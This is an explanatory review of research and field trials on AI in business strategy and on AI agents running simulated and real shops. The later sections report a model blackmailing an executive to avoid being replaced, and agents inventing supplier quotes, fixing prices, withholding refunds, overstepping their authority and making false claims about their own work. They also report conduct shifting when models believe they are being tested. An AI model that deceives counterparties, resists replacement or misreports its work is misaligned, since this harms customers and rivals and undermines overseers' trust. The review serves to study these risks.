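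Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, tried to make the allocation task more like a chief executive's job. In their test, CEO-Bench, a model receives conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, then moves money between business units. The models mostly produced plans that obeyed the rules, and were weakest at judging how bold to be. These results are at most suggestive, because all five models were small or old (one was Claude 3.5 Haiku) and each played the 13 scenarios only once. The same model also played the advisers and made the decision, so there was no real disagreement to manage. Two of the three lowest-ranked models got the highest scores on the hardest scenarios, which suggests that the results are noisy.

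### Managers who decide with AI's help

Most companies that use AI for strategy leave the decision to a manager, so they need to know whether AI improves managers' judgement. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim tested this with managers working under time pressure. According to Technology and Innovation Management's *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), managers with AI considered more factors but did not show better strategic foresight, and they felt more overloaded and less responsible for the result.

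This seems inconsistent with the Kickstarter results, where a manager could have done far better by copying Gemini. Perhaps managers used the AI to lengthen their list of considerations, then weighed the list as badly as before. Someone choosing between two suppliers gains little from a tenth criterion if the decision depends on the first two. The contrast may also simply reflect differences in the experiments' tasks and AI systems.

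AI can make a manager's judgement worse while making it look better. Allen and McDonald recount a 2023 experiment in which 758 BCG consultants did various tasks, some using OpenAI's GPT-4. On many tasks, the AI raised the quality of their work by more than 40%. But one business case, which required making sense of messy company data, was beyond the model's abilities. Consultants who used AI on that case were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, though they finished faster and their write-ups received higher marks. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case. Boards still face the same danger, because directors who judge memos by how well they are argued would have preferred the wrong ones in this experiment.

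Csaszar and colleagues cite work by Camuffo and co-authors, who compared a general chatbot with a "copilot" that guides users through the problem. In that comparison, the tool's design determined whether people evaluated the AI's suggestions critically or passively handed over the decision.

Another risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models from 2025 30 business scenarios, some of which included a manager's instructions based on a flawed assumption. Some models challenged the assumption, while others complied and based their advice on it.

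The same study also tested vague requests. A manager who asks for "the strategy that worked in the economic crisis" could mean the 2008 crisis or the 2020 one, and a model may pick one without mentioning the other. When people cleared up such ambiguities first, the advice improved for both strategic and routine decisions, most of all in keeping to the manager's constraints. An automated grader, which the researchers checked against human judgements, scored the advice on criteria such as practicality and justification. Nobody carried out the decisions, so the study is better evidence that clear questions produce usable advice than that the advice was right.

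Sycophancy matters more in strategy than in most office work, because a mistaken plan often comes from the most senior person involved. A company can easily test for it, for example by planting an error in an acquisition proposal and showing the proposal to the model twice, once as the chief executive's idea and once as a competitor's. If the model finds the error only in the competitor's version, the board should not rely on it to criticise the chief executive's plans.

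### Forecasts for acquisitions

There is some evidence that AI forecasts help with acquisitions, which are a more typical strategic decision than Kickstarter campaigns. Qu, Kumar and Tong used machine learning to predict how the stock market would react to a deal's announcement. Technology and Innovation Management reports that such predictions improved the choice of deals and companies to buy. This does not show that a board can trust a chatbot to argue for or against a merger, because the system that made the predictions is a different kind of AI, one that finds statistical patterns in data.

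The share price on the day of the announcement is also a limited measure of success. A rise shows that investors like the deal, but whether the two companies can merge their sales teams and keep their best engineers becomes clear only years later, and depends partly on the buyer's own managers. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work. Their Kickstarter test measures whether a model can predict how outsiders will respond, but not whether it can predict how well a company will carry out its plan.

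The gap between the predicted and the actual reaction was also associated with how long companies took to complete the deal, which the researchers interpret as a sign of learning. A buyer that already makes such forecasts has a reason to reconsider before it signs if it predicted a favourable reaction and its share price fell.

### Can a model trained on the past find a new strategy?

The strategy scholar Teppo Felin and his co-authors argue that a new strategy starts from a theory about something that doesn't exist yet, at a time when most of the available data count against it. An AI model learns from what people have already written and done, so it can extend existing patterns. Felin and Matthias Holweg therefore describe AI as "largely backward-looking and imitative", in a passage that Allen and McDonald quote. If Felin and his co-authors are right, better forecasts would not help a company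 with the highest level of causal reasoning, which is building a new model of how its market could work.

*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) bases a similar argument on how language models produce text. Training gives more weight to patterns that appear often, and the model then writes by choosing mostly from the most probable next words. McBride concludes that models are excellent at expressing what people have typically said about a subject, and that this same strength prevents them from making strategic and scientific breakthroughs.

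The inference from common words to common ideas is doubtful. "Rent out the crates instead of selling the cartons" uses only ordinary words but could be a new idea in a particular industry. Later stages of training also reward models for correct answers, even if those answers were rare in the original training text. Csaszar and colleagues point out that AI systems already discover physical laws and generate new hypotheses, so McBride's conclusion looks wrong about science. Strategy could still be harder, since a scientist can check a proposed law against measurements before anyone builds a factory that depends on it.

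The Kickstarter contest answers part of Felin's objection. The best models predicted which of the 30 projects customers would want, though they had never seen them before, so learning from the past evidently does allow some judgements about new products. But people had invented the products, and the models only chose between them. Csaszar and colleagues accept this limit, and claim that AI has an advantage in evaluating ventures, not in coming up with them.

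In the battery simulation, several of the most advanced models retreated to the established business, which seems to support Felin. But o3-mini also learned from past text, and it invested in the new technology at about the right time, so the retreat can't be an unavoidable result of learning from the past. A more likely cause is something in how developers trained the later models, and they could presumably change that training. Allen and McDonald suggest that training for coding, chat and science may have made models worse at handling uncertainty.

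The success of o3-mini isn't a strong reply to Felin either. Using the profits of an old business to fund its replacement is a standard lesson in business courses, and it surely appears many times in the models' training data. Changing the company's name prevented them from recalling the solution to this game, but they could still recognise the type of problem. The accelerator study has a similar limitation, because Csaszar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 plans for businesses that entrepreneurs had already chosen.

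Analogies come closer to the creative part of strategy. A company that sees its market as a version of another market may find options that its competitors have missed. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared how well people and models draw analogies. Technology and Innovation Management reports that the models were better at finding candidate analogies but not at matching them to the problem. Csaszar and colleagues contradict this summary, citing the same study as showing that models are better at matching. If the summary is right, a planning team could ask AI for 50 comparable markets and then choose the few that fit its problem without relying on AI.

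The most recent evidence comes from tests on research work, not business strategy. In these tests, which Hong ran in November 2026, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A strategy team that asked such a model to propose options and then pick the best one would be relying on it for two tasks it is likely to do poorly. These results are consistent with Felin's argument but don't prove it, because people who are short of time also reuse old ideas.

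Even if Felin is right, the objection matters less for most decisions than for a few famous ones. A carton manufacturer deciding whether to build a second factory needs a sensible estimate of demand, costs and its competitors' likely response, not an original idea. The objection matters most when a company's advantage depends on believing something that its rivals consider wrong.

None of these experiments let an AI system frame the problem, propose a strategy and then carry it out. In a direct test, researchers would ask models and managers for strategies for the same 200 companies, have each company adopt one at random, and compare the results five years later. Few companies would agree to take part, and the models would be obsolete before the results arrived. In a cheaper version, researchers would train a model only on text from before a certain year, then check whether it proposes strategies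 that later succeeded. But a model that produces a thousand proposals will include a few good ones by luck. The researchers would also need to know how many of the others would have failed, which they couldn't observe because no company tried them.

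## Experiments on misconduct when AI is given a business goal

In the battery simulation, a model could act only by submitting 14 numbers a year, so it could not lie to a supplier or strike a deal with a competitor. An AI agent in Vending-Bench 2 can do both, because it runs a vending machine for a simulated year and buys, sells and negotiates as it sees fit. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in business settings, built Vending-Bench 2 to test whether an agent can stay on task for that long. The logs have also become some of the most detailed evidence of how agents treat customers and competitors when their only goal is to make money.

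### A year with a vending machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. If it fails to pay for ten days in a row, the business closes. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders snacks and drinks, restocks the machine and sets prices. The simulator writes the suppliers' replies and determines what customers buy. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added to the original *Vending-Bench* (2025) suppliers who may try to cheat the agent, deliveries that can arrive late or never, and customers who ask for refunds.

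The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs. Refunds lower it, and a lie that gets a supplier to cut its price raises it. In Wang and Huang's terms, the evaluation covers one dimension of quality and leaves out everything else an owner might care about. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, over five times the best model's result so far.

In the Arena version, usually four agents run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can see one another's prices and stock, exchange emails, and send each other money or goods, but each agent's score depends only on its own profit. They can use email to combine their orders to meet a supplier's minimum, which is ordinary cooperation, but also to agree on retail prices, which competition law forbids real companies from doing.

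### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earned a record $8,017.59 in February 2026, partly by lying. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had earned $5,478.16. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 told one supplier it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had also ordered from their competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%. The model also quoted rival offers that appear nowhere in the simulation's data and falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* notes.

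In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model also raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a competitor ran short. Only the cartel would be illegal, because charging more when a competitor runs out is a form of competition, even if an unattractive one. News reports tend to list the two actions together.

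Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, behaved in much the same way. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and that the company had found no instance of the earlier deception. The model threatened competitors with a price war if they dropped below the agreed price. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7.

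Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier misconduct. Claude Fable 5 invented a competing quote to pressure a supplier, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did.

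Five runs are very few, so Andon Labs also used other business simulations. In these, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. But the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference.

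In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed.

That cent can be worth a lot because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest machine. Suppose they buy 300 bottles. At the agreed price, each machine sells 100 and makes $65. If one machine charges a cent less and attracts every customer, it sells all 300 and makes $192, until its competitors notice.

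Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). These counts would be more informative with the number of truces each model joined, since a model that joins more has more to break. The refund figures are easier to interpret. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54, while Sol refunded $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. It was right about the penalty, because agents could report misconduct to "management", but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

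| Model | Profit | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 alone, then a record | Lied to suppliers and a customer; organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Still the best score alone in June | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, less often; no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7; behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena | Proposed cartels; lied to a supplier |
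| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 alone, a record; about $7,000 in the July Arena round | Invented quotes; broke 11 truces; paid almost no refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 in the same round, in first place | Proposed a price floor and undercut it; broke two truces |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 in the same round | Broke one truce |

The July figures come from TechFeed, which attributes the $11,182 to the solo test, while TechRepublic attributes it to the competition. TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. That description and the July results could both be correct if Anthropic's tests included few situations where lying earns money.

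Companies can now buy newer models than any in the table. Conduct improved between some successive Claude releases and worsened between others, so a good result for one version does not reliably predict how the next will behave. A buyer would need to repeat the test after each upgrade.

### Does misconduct pay?

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and earned less. Honesty may not explain the lower earnings, since most of the failures Andon Labs lists have little to do with it. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left the vending machine mostly empty. It priced Coke well above its competitors and, when sales stopped, wrote about "premium positioning". Part of the problem was apparently that it reasoned too much, which filled its working memory and forced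 it to condense its records more often. It did much better with a lower reasoning setting.

Honesty may have put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage in negotiations, where Opus 4.7 got prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. But the other results in the table do not fit the idea that misconduct wins. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its Arena runs and came last, while Sol paid far more in refunds than Opus 5 and still finished first.

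In a broader comparison, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 models by how much they earned alone and by how often their Arena emails contained misconduct. The two rankings were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07.

This doesn't prove that an honest agent loses nothing. GPT-5.5 refused to join cartels, but a seller outside a cartel can benefit from it by slightly undercutting its members. The evidence does suggest that a company can't use profit as a warning sign, because an agent that breaks the law may produce mediocre results and a very profitable one may be behaving well.

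### What the agents wrote to one another

Striking examples show that misconduct happens but not how often. Li and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Andon Labs, therefore examined all 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 Arena runs with 13 models:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted each email into a category without knowing which models had sent and received it.
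2. The same model picked out factual claims, such as a statement that the sender had already paid, and ordinary software checked them against the simulator's records.
3. It then read a summary of the sender's reasoning just before the email, looking for signs of intent.

This method flagged 12.6% of emails as containing a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Such emails appeared in every run and came from three-quarters of the agents. Repeating the whole procedure with models from Google and OpenAI as the classifier gave 11.5% and 10.4%. All three classifiers may miss a lot of misconduct. One researcher labelled 50 emails by hand, and each classifier found only 57% of those the researcher considered misconduct.

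False factual claims made up about 65% of the flagged emails, and collusion about 21%. That bears on whether the agents meant to do wrong. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied 20 models in the same simulation with Harper Jung, thinks they did. He told the Harvard Gazette in *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) that the misconduct "was not an accident". His examples include three agents that formed a cartel, named it the Bay Street Triumvirate, and fell out when one caught another undercutting the price.

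Li and colleagues found much less evidence of intent. Reasoning was available for 218 flagged emails and confirmed a deliberate plan in 33 (15%). None of those 33 was a false factual claim, and the share among other kinds of misconduct was 38%. Many of the price agreements therefore seem deliberate, but intent remains unproven for most of the false statements. The summaries can also leave out intentions. In 69 emails that had looked harmless, the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misleading the recipient.

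False claims about payments show how hard it can be to tell lying from error. The agent could have checked all 137 of these claims against its own bank records, and in 73% of cases it had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. It may have been lying, or it may have lost track after thousands of messages. A trading partner waiting for money is misled either way, but the company that deployed the agent should care which it was because the remedies differ. Making the agent compare each claim with the records before sending it might prevent mistakes, but stopping deliberate deception would require software that blocks the email.

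An agent's conduct also varied with its situation. Its odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one, which would turn a 10% chance into roughly 15%. Low stock was associated with a similar increase, although that link weakened when other models classified the emails. These are correlations, so they don't establish that one misaligned email causes another. If it does, a company that tests its purchasing agent only with honest suppliers will underestimate how often the agent misbehaves.

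### How far the instructions invite it

The agent in Vending-Bench 2 is instructed to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" over the year. Manthorpe saw this as the obvious explanation for Opus 4.6's behaviour. Li and colleagues searched archived copies for words related to deception and collusion, and describe the Arena's instructions as neither encouraging nor forbidding misconduct. A search of that kind would not pick up "whatever it takes". A manager who says this to an employee isn't ordering fraud, but is hardly encouraging the employee to raise ethical objections.

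The wording of an objective can vary much more widely. *When Agents Collude* (2026) uses three versions of the objective for AI agents that manage a stock portfolio. The neutral version is to act in the company's interest. The second states that the agents' only purpose is to maximise returns and that profit is the only measure of their performance. The "ruthless" version encourages any action that raises profit, including actions that people would normally call unethical. The vending instruction falls between the second and the third.

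The instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because models under much the same instructions behaved very differently. Misaligned emails made up 3.5% of the total for one model and 38.1% for another, though some models sent too few emails for a precise rate. A developer's training evidently affects how a model interprets a demand for profit. The instruction could still raise the rate for all of them. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same year with and without a sentence such as "stay within the law". A hint of the likely result comes from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems. TechRepublic reports that an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

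In the experiments that Soltes and Jung describe, the simulation added to the pressure on agents by charging them for their own reasoning as well as the daily fee. The logs show that agents first considered refund requests carefully but came to dismiss most of them, often unread, because thinking about a refund also cost money. Real companies also pay for every word a model generates. An AI customer service agent with a tight computing budget could start dismissing requests in the same way without any instruction to mistreat customers.

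An agent that has a margin target, no list of prohibited methods and no one reading its email is in nearly the same position as one told to do "whatever it takes", an instruction few companies would write. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which simulates trade between AI-run firms under pressure to meet targets, notes that collusion between firms at least needs a willing counterparty, so one agent that refuses can sometimes prevent it.

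### People who would rather not ask for a lie

The person who writes the objective may have a reason to keep it vague. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in experiments with several thousand participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and reported the result. Higher reports earned more money, so people could gain by lying. Some reported the result themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine through one of three interfaces.

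| Interface | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Rules | Specified what the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose a set of earlier reports, honest or dishonest, for the machine to learn from | About half |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

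To cheat with the first interface, a participant had to write down the lie, for example that the machine should report a six whenever the die showed a one. With the dial, the participant only had to turn it toward profit. The researchers attribute the difference to the vague goal, which let people benefit from dishonesty without having to ask for it. The dial may also have made profit look like a choice the experimenters approved of, which could account for part of the effect. Lying about a die for small sums is also very different from misleading a supplier. Still, the gap between 95% and 16% is so large that much of it probably reflects a real effect.

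In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for a person or for a language model. They didn't consistently ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out a fully dishonest request. Prohibitions specific to the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often.

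Vending-Bench suggests that an agent like Opus 5 may give a false quote even when a department head has asked only for a higher margin. Since neither the department head nor the agent has to state an instruction to lie, an auditor who looks for one will find nothing.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Before these simulations attracted attention, the best-known experiments on misconduct came from a team led by Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Each model had a harmless business goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. From the messages, it learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

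Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the goal conflict separately. Some models blackmailed the executive when they faced only replacement, even by a system that would pursue the same goal. In a related scenario, some leaked confidential documents when the company's direction conflicted with their goal, although nobody was planning to replace them. When neither pressure was present, the models hardly ever misbehaved. This is fairly direct evidence that models can adopt staying switched on as an instrumental subgoal, an idea whose theoretical basis Thorstad disputes.

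The researchers designed the situation so that a harmful act was almost the only way to prevent the replacement, and they put the compromising material where the model would read it. An agent in a real company would usually have other options and much more irrelevant email, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often office agents will blackmail anyone.

Developers have since considerably reduced such behaviour through training. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. In 26 tests that tempted the models to break rules secretly, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* (2026) that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October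 2025, no longer use blackmail in the original test. It also found that training examples worked better when they explained the reasons for good conduct as well as demonstrating it.

Opus 4.6 is one of those later models, and it lied to suppliers and organised a cartel. Training that eliminates blackmail evidently does not eliminate dishonest business tactics. This may be because blackmail is clearly a crime, while bluffing about a rival's quote resembles ordinary haggling and is common in writing about business. Fable 5 fits this pattern, since it colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. More worryingly, Andon Labs speculates that the model may avoid the acts that are easiest to detect rather than those that do the most harm.

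### When a model recognises the test

The most common objection to the vending results is that many of these agents knew, or at least wrote, that they were in a simulation. People don't consider bluffing in a board game dishonest, and a model that invents a quote for an imaginary supplier has deceived no one. Fable 5 reasoned similarly when it considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If models behave this way only in games, the results are weak evidence of how they would treat real customers.

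Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs and one of the designers of Vending-Bench, rejects the comparison to playing a video game. People who play a video game know that it is a game. According to the company's reply, reported in Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, it is less clear that models can distinguish simulation from reality reliably enough to restrain themselves when it matters. A model has only text to judge by, and an email from a real supplier can be identical to one from a simulated supplier. Real business correspondence also contains enough odd names and implausible offers to look invented.

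Test awareness, a model's belief that it is in a test or a simulation, can also improve conduct. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider in its reasoning whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The model may have stated whichever conclusion fitted the action it was about to take, so the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. Schoen and colleagues found stronger evidence that such beliefs affect conduct. Their training made models mention more often that they might be in a test, and covert rule-breaking rose when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and fell when they added them.

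So the same kind of awareness can push a result either way, perhaps depending on what the model takes the situation to be. Training has rewarded good behaviour in what looks like a safety examination, and winning in what looks like a competition with a score. The low rates after training may therefore understate misconduct by deployed agents, while the vending results may overstate it.

When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, and sometimes speculated about which penalties the simulation might contain. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". If these stated reasons drove the decisions, which is uncertain, Opus 4.8 would be less trustworthy in a company where nobody checks its behaviour.

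Even a model that behaves badly only in simulations could harm a real business if it sometimes mistakes real work for a simulation. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 supplier emails a month and mistakes 2% of them for part of a simulation. It would write 200 replies a month to real people as if they were simulated. Rule-breaking also occurs outside simulations. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man's assistant that turned to hacking after he asked it to book a sold-out fitness class. Trials in real shops further reduce the uncertainty about whether misconduct in simulations carries over to real business, because the customers and money are real, although the model may still treat them as simulated.

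## Field trials in which AI ran real shops

In 2025, for an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where employees spent real money. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

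Part of this first phase was still simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to the agent. Its staff also restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

### Phase one: an eager shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month of trading in which the agent lost money. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Its steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without checking its costs, then bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

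The agent also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. One employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when they made up nearly all its customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to give in. By contrast, some later agents on Vending-Bench ignored refund requests to save money.

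On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning, it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

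The AI recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting in which security explained the episode as a prank, but no such meeting took place. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. The invented meeting did little harm because the shop was only the size of a fridge, but recording a payment that never happened could have been expensive.

### Phase two: records, procedures and an AI boss

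Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in phase two. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had changed several things along the way.

| Change | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Better decisions overall | Anthropic did not measure this separately |
| Customer records, and purchase costs visible beside the stock | Fewer forgotten orders and sales below cost | More reliable sourcing and pricing |
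| Payment links | Customers pay before the agent orders | Less risk of unpaid orders |
| Compulsory checks before each quote | Realistic prices and delivery times | Higher prices and longer waits; among the most effective changes |
| An AI chief executive | Targets and financial discipline | About 80% fewer discounts, but more refunds and store credits |
| A separate agent for custom merchandise | Let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drink | Decent profits on many of the products |

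The changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Customer behaviour also changed, because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic's ranking of what helped is therefore an informed judgement.

The compulsory checks are still the most useful finding for other companies. In phase one, the agent would immediately quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its instructions required it to look up both before answering. Anthropic summarized this as rediscovering the value of bureaucracy. The checks work like the fixed checkpoints that Safin and Balta describe, because the agent doesn't have to notice that a particular request is risky.

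The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the shopkeeper needed its approval for financial decisions. It turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Discounts fell and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund on a $20 item costs the shop $20, while a 10% discount costs it $2. A company that judged the chief executive by the number of discounts would have thought it a success. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

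Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. They sometimes spent the night sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence", until firmer instructions mostly stopped it. The shared blind spots support Kolt's warning that an AI monitor is prone to the failings of the agent it monitors. The merchandise agent did better, apparently because it had a clearly separate job. Dividing the work helped more than adding a manager in this shop, but one shop is too little evidence to show how AI agents should be organised in general.

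### Onions, a security guard and a disputed election

One failure of supervision began when an engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. The chief executive responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed price and the actual one. If the price had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed the engineer $140.

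The Onion Futures Act has banned such contracts in the United States since 1958. Neither agent raised this, and they were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the ban. The model might well have been able to describe the act if asked. But approval from a second copy didn't help, because neither copy checked the law.

In another incident, an employee reported shoplifting. The agent offered to make the employee its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and when a colleague pointed this out, it replied that the chief executive would have to approve the offer anyway.

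Staff also persuaded the agent to accept a false vote count in a poll to name the chief executive. The agent then announced that an employee, Mihir, had become the actual head of the business, and the people running the project had to retake control. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recounts how Wall Street Journal reporters, testing the system in their newsroom, got it to give away its whole stock.

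None of this cost much, partly because Anthropic never gave the agent access to a payment interface, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. Someone who fooled the agent could make it lose the stock in the fridge, but not the money in a bank account.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs removed that restriction in its next trial. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and the task of opening a store. Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, commissioned a mural, chose the products, interviewed job candidates by phone and hired staff. The store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

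The shop's stock was odd. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Nothing had a price tag, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna what things cost. According to Moneywise, Luna also failed to schedule any staff for the shop's second day.

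Some of Luna's conduct was worse than clumsy. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* notes that Luna didn't tell a candidate it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. An OECD incident database entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), says that Luna also made false statements about what it had done in the shop, surveilled employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is more useful for finding news reports than as evidence of intent. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) also reports unequal pay. With so few employees, a difference in pay could have many causes, but an employer would have to be able to explain it.

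In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker, and said it believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had responded with warnings and extra training. Luna then lost track of its own attendance policy because, as Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) explains, the staff handbook had dropped out of its working memory.

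The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* sets out what happened next:

1. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its rules.
2. It asked Luna to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
3. Luna recommended dismissal.
4. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

People therefore started and finished the process, and their question suggested the answer. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. This is evidence against the fear that an AI manager would be ruthless, at least in this case, but a manager that forgets its rules can also treat the next late employee quite differently.

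### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes these examples from Andon Labs' account. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

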